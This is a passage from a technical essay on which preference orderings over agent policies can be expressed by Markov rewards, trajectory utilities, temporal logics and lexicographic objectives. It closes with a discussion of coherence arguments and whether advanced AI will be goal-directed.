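Machina rejects the assumption that each branch can be judged separately. In his story, the child who loses the toss argues that the mother should toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat away outright. If she looked only at the future, she would have to agree after every toss. She refuses because the loser has already had a chance. Her answer depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, since the loser had a chance only if the other side would have won that child the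 treat. An appendix to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proposes a condition called "sequential consistency" that excludes this reasoning. Under this condition, the ranking of continuations after a given history can't depend on pasts that never happened.

John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) keeps Independence and changes how outcomes are described. Getting the dose through a fair coin toss is a different outcome from being given it without one, because only the second wrongs the other patient. The trajectory should therefore include the toss. If following the toss has utility 1 and giving a patient the dose without one has utility 0.8, the designer gets the intended ranking without violating any axiom.

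This works for a reinforcement learning agent only if the coin is part of the environment. A policy can also randomise through its own action probabilities, but when it picks Ann, its trajectory is identical to the one that "always give it to Ann" produces, so every trajectory utility assigns them the same value. The designer would have to add a coin to the environment and an action for tossing it. The utility could then penalise an agent that ignores the result or keeps tossing until Ann wins. But a designer who thinks the policy's own randomness is just as fair as a coin still can't express that view with a trajectory utility.

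Pitis describes a more general version of the problem. If an agent risks entering a dangerous region but never does, its trajectory may look harmless, and it isn't clear whether to judge the trajectory by what happened or by what could have happened. He therefore ranks "prospects", each combining a starting state with a policy. Even so, his proof treats a random choice between policies as a gamble over them, so Independence still makes the fair coin toss tie with its two results.

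Broome recognised that his move could also make any preference consistent with the axioms. Suppose a designer prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" count as different outcomes, the cycle disappears and Transitivity no longer rules out any preferences. In the extreme case, the trajectory records which policy the agent is following, so the designer can give each policy any utility. Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. By this test, unfair treatment makes outcomes different, but the presence of another option usually doesn't.

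That restriction is sensible, but it requires someone to decide which differences matter before applying the axioms. The axioms alone therefore can't show that the designer's preference for a fair toss is unreasonable. Comparisons of expressive power avoid this dispute by fixing the environment, which also fixes what a trajectory contains. Adding a coin then counts as changing the environment, just like adding the last button pressed to the state in the two-room example.

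### From a trajectory utility to a reward

A utility that depends on whether the agent followed the toss has to take an earlier step into account, which the four axioms allow. Under these axioms, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* defines a history-dependent reward as the increase in utility from each transition, given the history so far. It adds a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to obtain a reward that depends only on the latest transition.

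Write t·A for a transition t followed by a history drawn from the distribution A. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that for all A and B

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. Putting the same transition in front of two futures can shrink the difference between them, but only by a factor that depends on that transition. The original statement uses preferences alone, because gambles let a designer compare differences without numbers. For γ(t) = ½ it is:

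⅔(t·A) + ⅓B ~ ⅔(t·B) + ⅓A

To derive the reward from the axiom, let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the transition t on its own. Then u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), and applying this repeatedly to three transitions gives r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃. The converse also holds, so preferences over distributions of finite histories satisfy the five axioms exactly when a reward of this form represents them. With ten possible transitions and a horizon of twelve steps, a designer may have to specify a trillion numbers for a trajectory utility, but only twenty for the reward and its discount factors.

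The hospital example violates the axiom. Suppose the agent tosses its coin in the pharmacy and then walks to the ward, where its state is the same however the coin landed. The designer assigns utility 1 if Ann gets the dose after heads or Ben gets it after tails, and 0 otherwise. Let d be the utility of giving the dose to Ann minus that of giving it to Ben, starting from the ward. The axiom requires γ · d = 1 for the walk after heads and γ · d = −1 for the walk after tails. No discount factors can satisfy both equations, even if they differ between the two walks, because d would have to be both positive and negative. The XOR ordering violates the axiom in the same way, because the better second button depends on the first.

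The remedy is again to keep the coin's result in the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also covers designers who observe more than the agent does. A designer who remembers the toss could compute the right reward on the ward, but the agent would still need to remember the toss to act on it.

Extra memory doesn't repair every objective. In another of the paper's examples, the agent receives a random first reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The objective is the expected return minus a multiple of its variance. If the multiple is large enough, the best policy always chooses the opposite of the first reward, so that the return is always 1. The paper attributes the problem to a violation of the temporal axiom and adds the first reward to the state. This recovers the best policy but not the whole ordering, because a variance penalty also violates Independence. With a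 multiple of four, a certain return of 1 ranks above a certain return of 0. If each is mixed equally with a certain 0, the order reverses, because the certain 1 becomes an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, while the certain 0 is still worth 0.

Because the theorem concerns finite histories, ranking policies that run forever requires another assumption. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* ranks one policy at least as high as another if, from some step onwards, its distribution over histories so far is always at least as good. Abel and Ho call this rule natural but "just one choice". It can leave policies unranked. Suppose there is no discounting, and one policy alternately gains 1 and loses 1, while another gains 0.5 once and nothing afterwards. The first policy's total alternates between 1 and 0 while the second's stays at 0.5, so neither stays ahead. A policy ordering has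 to be complete, so it would need another way to rank these two policies.

### Weaker and stronger versions

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar reward from a condition that is easier to grasp. Their condition, memorylessness, requires the designer to rank two futures that start from the same state the same way, whatever came before them. Together with the four axioms, it gives each transition a reward and a positive multiplier, which can be larger than 1, for everything that follows. Memorylessness is equivalent to the axiom in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* only if γ(t) must be above zero, although the paper presents the two as equivalent once γ(t) can be any non-negative number. If γ(t) is zero, the designer is indifferent to everything after t, and memorylessness forbids that if the designer would otherwise prefer some of those futures to others.

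With multipliers, two better outcomes can be worth less together than two worse ones. For example, a guest chooses a heavy dinner worth 1 or a sandwich worth 0, then a concert worth 3 or one worth 2. The dinner makes the guest sleepy, which multiplies the value of either concert by 0.1. The better concert is still preferable after either meal, as memorylessness requires. But the dinner and the better concert are worth 1.3 together, less than the 2 for the sandwich and the worse concert.

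A stronger condition, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity, rules this out. It sets every multiplier to 1, so the utility is a plain sum, and improving both parts of a trajectory always improves the whole. A constant discount factor can still be represented as a chance of stopping. If the process ends with a probability of 10% after each step, the expected plain sum equals the discounted sum with γ = 0.9. Their strongest condition makes utility depend only on the first and last states, which suits chess but not figure skating, where how the athlete reaches the end matters.

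None of the weaker conditions gives the single discount factor of an ordinary Markov reward. Subramani and colleagues list this as a caveat to all three sets of theorems, while Pitis considers the extra freedom an advantage. He assumes versions of the usual four axioms. He also requires indifference between policies that generate the same process from a given state, agreement between the agent's plans before and after it acts, and convergence when the agent follows a policy for longer and longer before switching to another. Together these conditions give a reward and a discount factor for each state and action. The discount factor may exceed 1 at some steps as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

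Pitis gives the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on these paths has utilities of 100, 0 and 50 respectively. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes with jumps, and his axioms permit all seven utilities together. No fixed discount factor can reproduce them all. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that match the utilities of the high path and the four routes with jumps give the low path −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

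Pitis nevertheless proves that for any fixed discount factor γ below 1, exactly one reward function keeps the best policy optimal and gives the correct values for that policy and for any single departure from it. However, the same reward function can rank worse policies in the wrong order.

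## What ranking policies directly adds

A trajectory utility scores each trajectory separately and averages the scores, so it can't express some objectives. A designer may want to set a minimum probability for an outcome, compare what happens in different runs, specify behaviour in states the agent never reaches, or give one aim absolute priority over another. A policy ordering can express all of these. Subramani and colleagues give examples that trajectory utilities and slightly more expressive formalisms can't express, using environments with no more than three states.

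### Requirements on a probability

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, one leading to A and the other to B, and then stays there permanently. Policies differ only in p, the probability of choosing A. The designer wants p to be at least ½ but doesn't think that a higher value is better. Policies with p ≥ ½ therefore tie with each other, as do those with p < ½, and every policy in the first group ranks above every policy in the second.

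Under a trajectory utility, the value of a policy is p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B). The policies with p = 1 and p = ½ must tie, so

u(A) = ½u(A) + ½u(B)

and therefore u(A) = u(B). But then every policy ties, including the one that never chooses A. The underlying problem is that the value is a straight line in p. It can rise, fall or stay level, but it can't rise and then level off.

The designer can easily express the objective by applying a function after taking the expectation. Let reaching A earn 1 and reaching B earn 0, so that the expected return is p, and let f(x) be 1 if x is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. The policies with p = 0.6 and p = 0.8 then both score f(p) = 1. If the designer instead applies f to each return before averaging, the policies score 0.6 and 0.8, because f leaves returns of 0 and 1 unchanged. A strictly increasing function applied after the expectation would never change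 the ranking. The threshold function changes it only by giving the same score to policies with different expected returns.

Ordinary service targets can resemble thresholds of this kind, but they often concern frequencies within one trajectory. Suppose a delivery company promises that at least 95% of its parcels will arrive on time. If a trajectory contains 100 deliveries, its utility can be 1 if at least 95 are on time and 0 otherwise. A policy that delivers each parcel on time with probability 0.95, independently of the others, then has a value of 0.62, while a policy with probability 0.97 has a value of 0.92, so greater reliability is still better. If the deliveries never end, however, the long-run share that arrives on time equals the policy's probability of delivering each parcel on time, with probability 1. A utility that only requires this share to be at least 95% therefore ranks all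 policies with a probability of 0.95 or more equally. A trajectory utility can thus impose the threshold on a choice that the agent repeats for ever, but not on a choice that it makes once.

Rules for combining several rewards often have the same difficulty. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rules that rank policies by their expected returns under several Markov rewards. In the environment with A and B, let one reward pay 1 for reaching A and another pay 1 for reaching B, so that the expected returns are p and 1 − p. Three of their rules then give these rankings:

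| Rule | Ranking of the policies |
|---|---|
| The higher the smaller of the two returns, the better | best at p = ½, worse towards 0 and 1 |
| The more returns that reach a minimum, here 0.3 each, the better | p from 0.3 to 0.7 tie for best, and all others tie |
| Maximise the return for B, provided that the return for A is at least ½ | best at p = ½, then worse up to p = 1, followed by p just below ½ and so on down to 0 |

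None of these rankings comes from a straight line, so no trajectory utility induces them. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if a single Markov reward can reproduce a rule's ranking, with the same states and discount factor, then a weighted sum of the original rewards can too. They compare this with Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

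With enough reward functions, a function of expected returns can express every objective that a function of the trajectory distribution can. Subramani and colleagues use one reward function for each possible transition, which equals 1 when the agent makes that transition and 0 otherwise. The expected returns form the occupancy measure, which determines the trajectory distribution for stationary policies. In the stay-or-leave environment with γ = 0.9, for example, a policy with 2.86 expected stays and 0.71 expected departures has a ratio of departures to stays of 0.25. This ratio equals α / (1 − α), so α must be 0.2. An environment with 100 states and 10 actions would need 100,000 reward functions, and Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that specifying so many may be infeasible.

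### Comparing trajectories with each other

An automated shuttle can arrive at 9:00 or at 9:30. Passengers can plan around either time if it is always the same, so the designer requires any two runs to arrive within ten minutes of each other. Always arriving at 9:00 is then as good as always arriving at 9:30, and both are better than a mixture. A list of permitted trajectories can't express this requirement, because it would have to permit both arrival times and so would also permit the mixture. A trajectory utility can't either, because it gives any mixture of equally good trajectories the same value as each trajectory alone, as it did with Ann and Ben.

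Subramani and colleagues prove the same thing for an objective that penalises entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choice of action is. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0 when the agent always picks the same action and 0.69 when it picks between two actions with equal probability. If the two actions lead to trajectories with equal returns, an entropy penalty ranks always picking either one above every mixture of the two. Many learning algorithms instead use an entropy bonus to keep the agent exploring, which ranks the even mixture highest.

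Entropy is an expected value, as expected reward is, but the quantity it averages depends on the policy as well as the trajectory. That quantity is −log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of the action the agent takes. For action A, it is 0.69 if the agent chooses A half the time and 0.11 if it chooses A 90% of the time, although the trajectory is the same.

Ordinary caution doesn't require comparing trajectories, and a trajectory utility can express it, as the square root did for the mining company. But Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can turn the return into any of the standard risk-averse utilities across all conceivable trajectories. The shuttle's requirement does involve comparing trajectories, because how good one arrival time is depends on the arrival times of other runs.

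Computer scientists call requirements like this "hyperproperties". Clarkson and Schneider coined the term in 2008 for properties that relate several executions of a computer system, according to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025). *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) defines them formally, using "trace" for a sequence of states. A trace property is a set of infinite traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's entire set of traces is one of those sets. For the shuttle, the permitted sets include "only 9:00" and "only 9:30" but not "9:00 and 9:30".

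Privacy is a typical hyperproperty. Suppose a care robot's owner is ill or well with equal probability, and the robot turns left or right when it leaves the house. A neighbour sees which way it turns but shouldn't learn anything about the owner's health. For every trajectory with an ill owner, there must therefore be one with a well owner in which the robot turns the same way, and vice versa. Write left-right for the policy that turns left if the owner is ill and right if the owner is well, and name the other policies similarly. The designer's ranking of the deterministic policies is

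left-left ~ right-right ≻ left-right ~ right-left

Each policy's value is the average of the utilities of its two trajectories, one with an ill owner and one with a well owner. The two private policies together use each of the four possible trajectories once, and so do the two revealing ones. Both pairs therefore have the same total value, so the private policies cannot both be better than both revealing ones.

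The same sums ruled out a Markov reward for the XOR ordering in the two rooms. In that example, the agent visited both rooms in one trajectory, so a reward machine could compare one press with the next. Even a complete record of the trajectory doesn't help here, because no trajectory includes both an ill owner and a well one.

The privacy example also shows that removing traces from a system can make it violate a hyperproperty. A robot that turns left or right at random, whatever the owner's health, satisfies the requirement. If it stops turning right when the owner is ill, a right turn reveals that the owner is well. Removing traces can never make a system violate a trace property it already satisfies.

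A requirement on sets of traces is weaker than one on probabilities. Suppose the robot turns left 99% of the time if its owner is ill and 1% of the time if its owner is well. All four trajectories are possible, so the robot meets the requirement on sets. But a neighbour who sees it turn left can be 99% sure that the owner is ill. A function of the trajectory distribution can measure this leak, for example as the difference between the two probabilities of turning left, which is 0.98 here.

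### What other temporal logics can state

These results don't show that temporal logic in general can't express such requirements. The comparison by Subramani and colleagues covers only LTL formulas scored by their probability of being true, which are trajectory utilities and so have all the limits described above.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express the threshold because it has formulas that are true if an event's probability reaches a given bound, such as "eventually A, with probability at least one half". Scoring a policy 1 if this formula is true and 0 if it is false gives exactly the designer's ordering. LTL can also express "eventually A", but the usual score for an LTL formula is the probability that it holds, with no comparison to a bound.

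*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) defines HyperLTL, which extends LTL with the quantifiers "for all traces" and "for some trace". *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) illustrates it with a formula that requires traces to agree at every step on whether a statement *a* is true. In two of the paper's example traces, *a* is true at the first two steps and false at the third, and together they satisfy the formula. Adding a third trace in which *a* is false at the first step violates it. HyperLTL can also express the robot's privacy requirement that for every trace there is some trace with the opposite state of health and the same turn.

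*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* notes that HyperLTL cannot express many hyperproperties, and that HyperLTL and epistemic temporal logic, which describes what agents know, can each express properties that the other cannot. HyperLTL also ignores how likely each trace is, so it accepts the robot that leaks its owner's health 99% of the time. In the stay-or-leave environment, every policy with α strictly between 0 and 1 has the same set of possible traces, so no HyperLTL formula can tell these policies apart, although a reward of 1 per stay ranks them all.

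A single formula in either logic also divides policies into only two classes, those that satisfy it and those that don't. This is enough to express a requirement but not a detailed ranking. A designer could combine several formulas, but would then have to specify a rule for weighing them, and that rule would be part of the objective.

### States the agent never reaches

A policy ordering can rank one policy above another even when both have the same trajectory distribution, whereas any objective that depends only on that distribution must tie them.

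In the version of the stay-or-leave environment where the agent can do c or d once it is outside, two policies that always stay can differ in which action they would take if they were outside. Both generate a single trajectory, in which the agent stays forever. Because their trajectory distributions are identical, every function of the trajectory distribution gives the two policies the same number, and every ordering of trajectory distributions ties them. A function that assigns numbers directly to policies can give one of them 1 and the other 0. Subramani and colleagues use essentially this example to prove that such functions can express something that orderings of trajectory distributions cannot.

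It is debatable whether an objective should separate these policies. One reason to do so is that the designer's model of the environment may be wrong. If somebody pushes the agent outside, the two policies behave differently, and d may be dangerous. But a designer who worries about this can include the push in the environment. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a push at each step gives the policies different trajectory distributions, and an ordinary trajectory utility can then penalise d.

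Another reason is that others may react to what the agent would do. A burglar who knows that a guard would never leave its post need not fear the guard elsewhere in the building. But the burglar responds to the policy itself, and the environments considered here respond only to states and actions, so modelling the burglar properly again requires changing the environment.

The remaining case is a designer who objects to the disposition itself, even if there is no chance of the agent ever acting on it. Only an objective that applies directly to policies can express this view. The view is coherent, but holding it means giving up the idea that an objective is about what happens. Observing the agent in its own environment could never reveal the disposition, so somebody would have to inspect the policy itself or test it in a different environment.

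For stationary policies, ranking trajectory distributions is as expressive as ranking policies if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. If two stationary policies differ in some state, the agent sometimes starts there, and the policies then give different probabilities to its first action, so their trajectory distributions differ. The difference in value can still be tiny. If the agent starts outside one time in a thousand, and a trajectory has utility 0 if the agent ever does d and 1 otherwise, the policies that always stay differ in value by only 0.001. A policy ordering can rank one above the other without weighting their difference by how often the agent starts outside.

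Instructions can also concern what an agent *could* do, rather than what it *would* do. Skalse and Abate call these instructions modal and consider examples such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to return, but it must keep the option open. Whether it does so depends on the transition probabilities, not on the agent's plans for states it never visits.

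In a fixed environment, a Markov reward is enough to express a modal instruction. The stay-or-leave agent can never come back inside, so a penalty for leaving expresses the instruction. If the door opened both ways, leaving would be harmless and the same penalty would be wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal reward has an equivalent ordinary reward in each environment, but that no single ordinary reward works in all environments unless the modal reward doesn't actually depend on the environment. They consider a separate reward for each environment inadequate, since a designer would have to work out by hand which states allow a return. Comparisons based on policy orderings leave out this problem because they allow a new objective for every environment. The branching-time logic CTL can state many such instructions in a form that applies to different environments, but LTL can't because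 it describes only what actually happens.

### Rankings without numbers

Suppose an agent chooses A or C, then B or D, and then stops. Neither choice affects which state comes next. Let x be the probability of A and y the probability of B, so that each policy corresponds to a point (x, y) in a square. The designer always prefers the policy with the higher x and compares y only when two policies have exactly the same x, so (0.501, 0) ranks above (0.5, 1). This ranking is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next.

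A weighted sum such as 1,000x + y approximates this ranking but fails when the values of x differ by less than 0.001. It scores (0.5, 1) at 501 and (0.5005, 0) at 500.5, although the second should rank higher. A larger weight works for smaller differences, but some differences will always be too small for it.

No function J from policies to real numbers can represent the ranking. Subramani and colleagues prove this with an argument that goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954. Suppose such a function existed.

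- For each x, the policy (x, 1) beats (x, 0). The numbers from J(x, 0) to J(x, 1) therefore form an interval of positive length.
- If x′ is greater than x, then (x′, 0) beats (x, 1). The interval for x′ therefore lies entirely above the interval for x, and the two don't overlap.
- Every interval of positive length contains a fraction of two whole numbers. Choosing one from each interval gives a different fraction for every x.

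This is impossible because there are more values of x than there are fractions. An infinite list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on can include every fraction, but not every real number between 0 and 1.

The argument works only if there is a continuum of policies. On a finite set, every ranking has a numerical form, since the designer can score each policy by the number of policies ranked below it. For example, the deterministic policy that chooses A and B gets 3, A and D gets 2, C and B gets 1, and C and D gets 0. A similar method works for any set of policies that can be put in an infinite list. The policy at position i gets the weight 1/2^i, and each policy's score is the total weight of the policies ranked below it.

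Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so in practice the set of policies is finite. If x and y can only be 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, there are 10,201 policies, and 101x + y ranks them all correctly. At higher precision, the score needs more digits than each probability does. If each probability has 53 binary digits, there are about 2^106 policies in strict order, so the score needs about 106 binary digits, twice as many as a double-precision number holds.

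Restricting the ranking to a finite set of policies removes only this obstacle. No trajectory utility represents the threshold on reaching A, even if the designer considers only p = 0, p = ½ and p = 1, and none represents the privacy ranking of four deterministic policies. Both rankings can be represented by assigning a number to each policy, but those numbers aren't expected trajectory utilities.

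### Absolute priority for safety

Safety is the most common reason for wanting a lexicographic ranking. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* starts from a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner. If a designer's preferences over gambles satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence but not necessarily Continuity, a list of utilities represents them. The designer compares two gambles by the expected value of the first utility on the list, then by that of the second if they tie on the first, and so on.

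Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list is. The paper therefore adds an axiom called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any gamble with a positive probability of it is worse than every gamble with zero probability of it. This contradicts Continuity, as does the refusal to accept any risk of injury in exchange for an earlier delivery.

This axiom and Continuity for safe gambles together lead to a list of exactly two utilities. The unsafe outcome has the pair (−1, 0), and a safe outcome has the pair (0, u′), where u′ is its ordinary utility. Suppose one policy is safe with probability 0.99 and earns 10 when it is safe, while another is safe with probability 0.991 and earns 1. Their expected pairs are (−0.01, 9.9) and (−0.009, 0.991), so the second policy is better because its first entry is higher.

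If what happened earlier never changes how the designer ranks possible futures, the pair can be computed one step at a time. Let (v₁, v₂) be the pair for everything after a safe step with reward r and multiplier γ. The pair for the step and its future together is

(v₁, (1 + v₁)·r + γ·v₂)

The factor 1 + v₁ is the probability that the future is safe. It is needed because all unsafe trajectories are equally bad, so a reward has no value if disaster follows. Suppose the agent earns 5 now and has a 0.9 probability of a safe future, in which it earns another 10. With γ = 1, the second number is 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 13.5, which is 90% of the total of 15.

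The paper also shows that for many lexicographic objectives, as for ordinary rewards, some deterministic stationary policy is best from every starting state. When a designer instead maximises one reward subject to a minimum for another, as in the last rule in the earlier table, the best policy may have to randomise, and the best stationary policy may depend on where the agent starts. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* attributes the difference to Independence, which lexicographic priorities satisfy and constraints violate. However, its theorem assumes that every multiplier along the list is below 1, so over an infinite horizon it doesn't directly cover the paper's own safety utility, which uses a multiplier of 1 for the probability of staying safe.

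Absolute priority is demanding. Suppose one route has an accident risk of 0.1000% and takes six minutes, and another has a risk of 0.0999% and takes an hour. A designer who ranks safety lexicographically above travel time must choose the longer route. Travel time matters only when the risks are exactly equal, which will rarely happen with estimated risks. The paper says that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

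A natural remedy is to treat nearly equal risks as tied, but this can produce a cycle. Suppose differences in risk of up to 0.015 percentage points don't count, and the designer then prefers the faster route:

| Route | Accident risk | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.10% | 60 minutes |
| Centre | 0.11% | 40 minutes |
| South | 0.12% | 20 minutes |

Centre beats North and South beats Centre, because in each pair the risks are close and the winner is faster. But North beats South, because the difference in their risks is large enough to count. The comparisons aren't transitive, so they don't form a policy ordering. The designer can avoid the cycle by replacing absolute priority with a fixed threshold. If all risks up to 0.15% count as equally safe, South is best, followed by Centre and then North.

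Orderings of trajectory distributions can express lexicographic objectives that no function assigning a number to each policy can. Such a function can, however, distinguish policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches, even though these policies have the same trajectory distribution. A designer who wants to do both needs to order the policies directly. For example, the designer might rank the policies in the square by x, then by y, and then by what the agent would do in a state it never reaches.

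### Policies with memory

These comparisons all concern stationary policies. Some of the positive results fail once policies can depend on history, and among these, the results about the occupancy measure change most.

An agent has one state and two buttons, red and blue. One policy tosses a fair coin at every step to choose a button. Another tosses the coin once and presses the button it chose forever. Both policies press red with probability one half at every step, so their occupancy measures are equal for every discount factor. With γ = 0.9, each policy makes 5 discounted presses of each button on average.

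A reward machine that stores the last press and gives a reward of 1 for every repetition can distinguish the two policies. The policy that tosses once repeats its press at every step after the first, for a return of γ / (1 − γ) = 9. The policy that keeps tossing repeats its last press half the time, for a return of 4.5 in expectation. No function or ordering of occupancy measures can reproduce this difference, although over stationary policies such orderings can express everything reward machines can. The full trajectory distributions do differ, since tossing once produces only two trajectories, each with probability one half, while tossing at every step gives every individual trajectory a probability of zero.

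Subramani and colleagues' table for history-dependent policies leaves many entries open, including whether functions of the occupancy measure can express every reward machine. The two coin-tossing policies show that these functions can't. The same example shows that they can't express every LTL formula either, because "always red, or always blue" is true with probability one under the policy that tosses once and with probability zero under the other.

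An agent gains nothing from memory if its objective depends only on expected returns under Markov rewards. For every history-dependent policy there is a stationary one with the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected returns. This holds even when the objective is to maximise the smaller of two expected returns. Skalse and Abate suggest that this objective may require a non-stationary policy, because the better action may depend on which reward the agent has received so far. That is true if the policy must be deterministic, but a stationary policy that randomises does just as well. For example, suppose the agent presses one of two buttons at each step, and the red button earns 1 unit of one reward while the blue button earns 1 unit of the other. With γ = 0.9, the two expected returns always add up to 10, and choosing each button with probability 1/2 gives 5 for both.

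Memory also weakens the argument about unreached states. Suppose the agent in the stay-or-leave environment may start inside or outside. Two policies always stay when inside and always do c if they start outside, but after staying three times and then leaving, one would do c and the other would do d. Neither policy ever leaves, so their trajectory distributions are identical even though the agent sometimes visits each state.

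## Whether every behaviour maximises some trajectory utility

A trajectory utility can't express every ranking of policies, but it can rank any deterministic policy highest, however much memory the policy needs. Knowing that an agent maximises some trajectory utility therefore doesn't narrow down which deterministic policy it follows. AI researchers disagree about what this means for predictions about advanced AI, and moral philosophers have a similar dispute about theories of right and wrong.

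### The construction

The argument has four steps.

1. A deterministic policy π prescribes exactly one action after each possible history.
2. A trajectory contains every state and action, so it settles whether the agent ever departed from π.
3. Any function from trajectories to real numbers is a trajectory utility. One such function, u, is 1 if every action in the trajectory is the one π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.
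4. An agent that follows π never departs from it, so J(π) = 1. No policy can do better, because u is never above 1. So π is optimal.

For the policy "stay twice, then leave", u is 1 if the agent leaves after exactly two stays and 0 otherwise. Any policy with some chance of doing something else has a value below 1. In general, another policy ties with π only if it differs from π solely after histories it has no chance of reaching.

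The construction is interesting because its optimal policy is nearly unique. If ties didn't matter, a constant utility would be enough, since it makes every policy optimal, including those that act at random.

Requiring the utility to be continuous doesn't exclude any deterministic policy π either. Let the utility be 1 − γ^k if the agent takes k correct actions before first departing from π, and 1 if it never departs. With γ = 0.9, a departure after two correct actions gives 0.19, and one after twenty gives 0.88. π is still the best policy, and the utility is continuous because two trajectories that agree for T steps differ in utility by at most 0.9^T.

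This utility is also a discounted sum of rewards, with 1 − γ for each correct action as long as all earlier actions were correct. The condition on earlier actions matters if the process can end. Suppose π ends it at the third step, but would wait for ever if it failed to end it then. If every correct action earned 1 whatever came before, without discounting, following π would earn 3. An agent that didn't end the process at the third step would miss one reward, but could then earn any number of rewards by waiting.

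If π is deterministic and stationary, an ordinary Markov reward is enough to make it optimal. The designer gives a reward of 1 for the action π prescribes in each state and 0 for any other, so with γ = 0.9 only an agent that always takes the prescribed action reaches the maximum return of 10. Trajectory utilities can do the same for deterministic policies that need memory.

### Rankings and randomised policies

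The construction determines which policy comes first, but gives the designer little control over the rest of the ranking. For example, under the utility for "stay twice, then leave", staying three times before leaving has value 0, the same as leaving at once.

Most rankings of policies cannot be produced by any trajectory utility. Suppose an agent chooses once between A and B, and its policy can choose A with probability 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. These five policies can be ranked in 541 ways if ties are allowed. A trajectory utility can produce only three of these rankings, because a policy's expected utility is linear in its probability of choosing A. The threshold ordering is among the other 538.

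A randomised policy is also never the only optimum if the agent may use memory. The agent could make all its random choices before it starts, one for every history it might meet, and then follow the resulting deterministic policy, which may need memory. The value of the randomised policy is the average value of the deterministic policies that could result, and at least one of those has a value no lower than the average.

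This argument fails if the agent may use only stationary policies. The lots might tell it to do different things on two visits to the same state, which a stationary policy can't do. Suppose there is one state with two actions, a and b, and the utility is 1 if the agent begins with a and then b. A stationary policy that chooses a with probability p has the value

J = p(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of ¼ at p = ½. Both deterministic stationary policies have value 0, while an agent with memory can do a, then b, and get 1.

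A trajectory utility can make any probability q of choosing a optimal. Let the agent gain 2q if its first action is a, and lose 1 if its first two actions are both a. If it chooses a with probability p, the value is 2qp − p², which equals q² − (p − q)² and is highest at p = q. Every stationary policy in this environment, randomised or not, is therefore the only stationary optimum for some trajectory utility. The method depends on the agent returning to the same state. If the agent chooses only once between A and B, the value is linear in the probability of choosing A, so a randomised policy cannot be the only optimum.

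### The dispute about coherence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent, meaning they will appear to maximise expected utility. One of his examples of incoherence is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller has spent $150 to end up where they started. Yudkowsky expects strong optimisation to remove any waste of this kind that people could foresee.

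Some people infer from arguments like this that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Rohin Shah objected to this inference in 2018. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his argument that maximising some utility function doesn't imply being goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. One of Shah's examples is a robot that just twitches. Some utility function over histories is highest for exactly those twitches, but few people would say that the robot has a goal.

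Shah accepts that people may well build goal-directed AI. He claims that the theorems of expected-utility theory don't show that people will build it, so anyone who expects it needs another reason.

An observer has even less information than the construction assumes, because the observer sees one trajectory rather than a whole policy. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any observed history is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. For example, a traveller who goes round in circles might prefer doing so.

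*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but objects that an agent's behaviour will seem goal-directed when it is a good idea to model the agent as maximising expected utility. The twitching robot shows why this is plausible. Its utility is a copy of its behaviour, so nobody can use it to predict the next twitch without already knowing what that twitch will be. By contrast, the utility "win the game" helps predict a strong chess player's moves in positions nobody has seen before.

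Grace argues that coherence arguments may give reasons against a behaviour even if they don't rule it out. She treats them as descriptions of incentives, which act on agents, on their designers and through competition. For example, a traveller who wants money has a reason to stop paying to go in circles. Learning to love going in circles would also remove the inconsistency, but it wouldn't save the traveller any money.

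Each reply is consistent with the construction but adds a fact, either about which models are useful or about what agents and designers already want. Training can supply such a fact too. If a designer rewards a travelling agent for the money it has left at the end of the day, successful training will stop it from travelling the circuit, even though some trajectory utility would make the circuit optimal. This effect of training seems a better reason to expect goal-directed agents than the theorems alone, but it depends on how people train them.

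### Restricting what the utility may depend on

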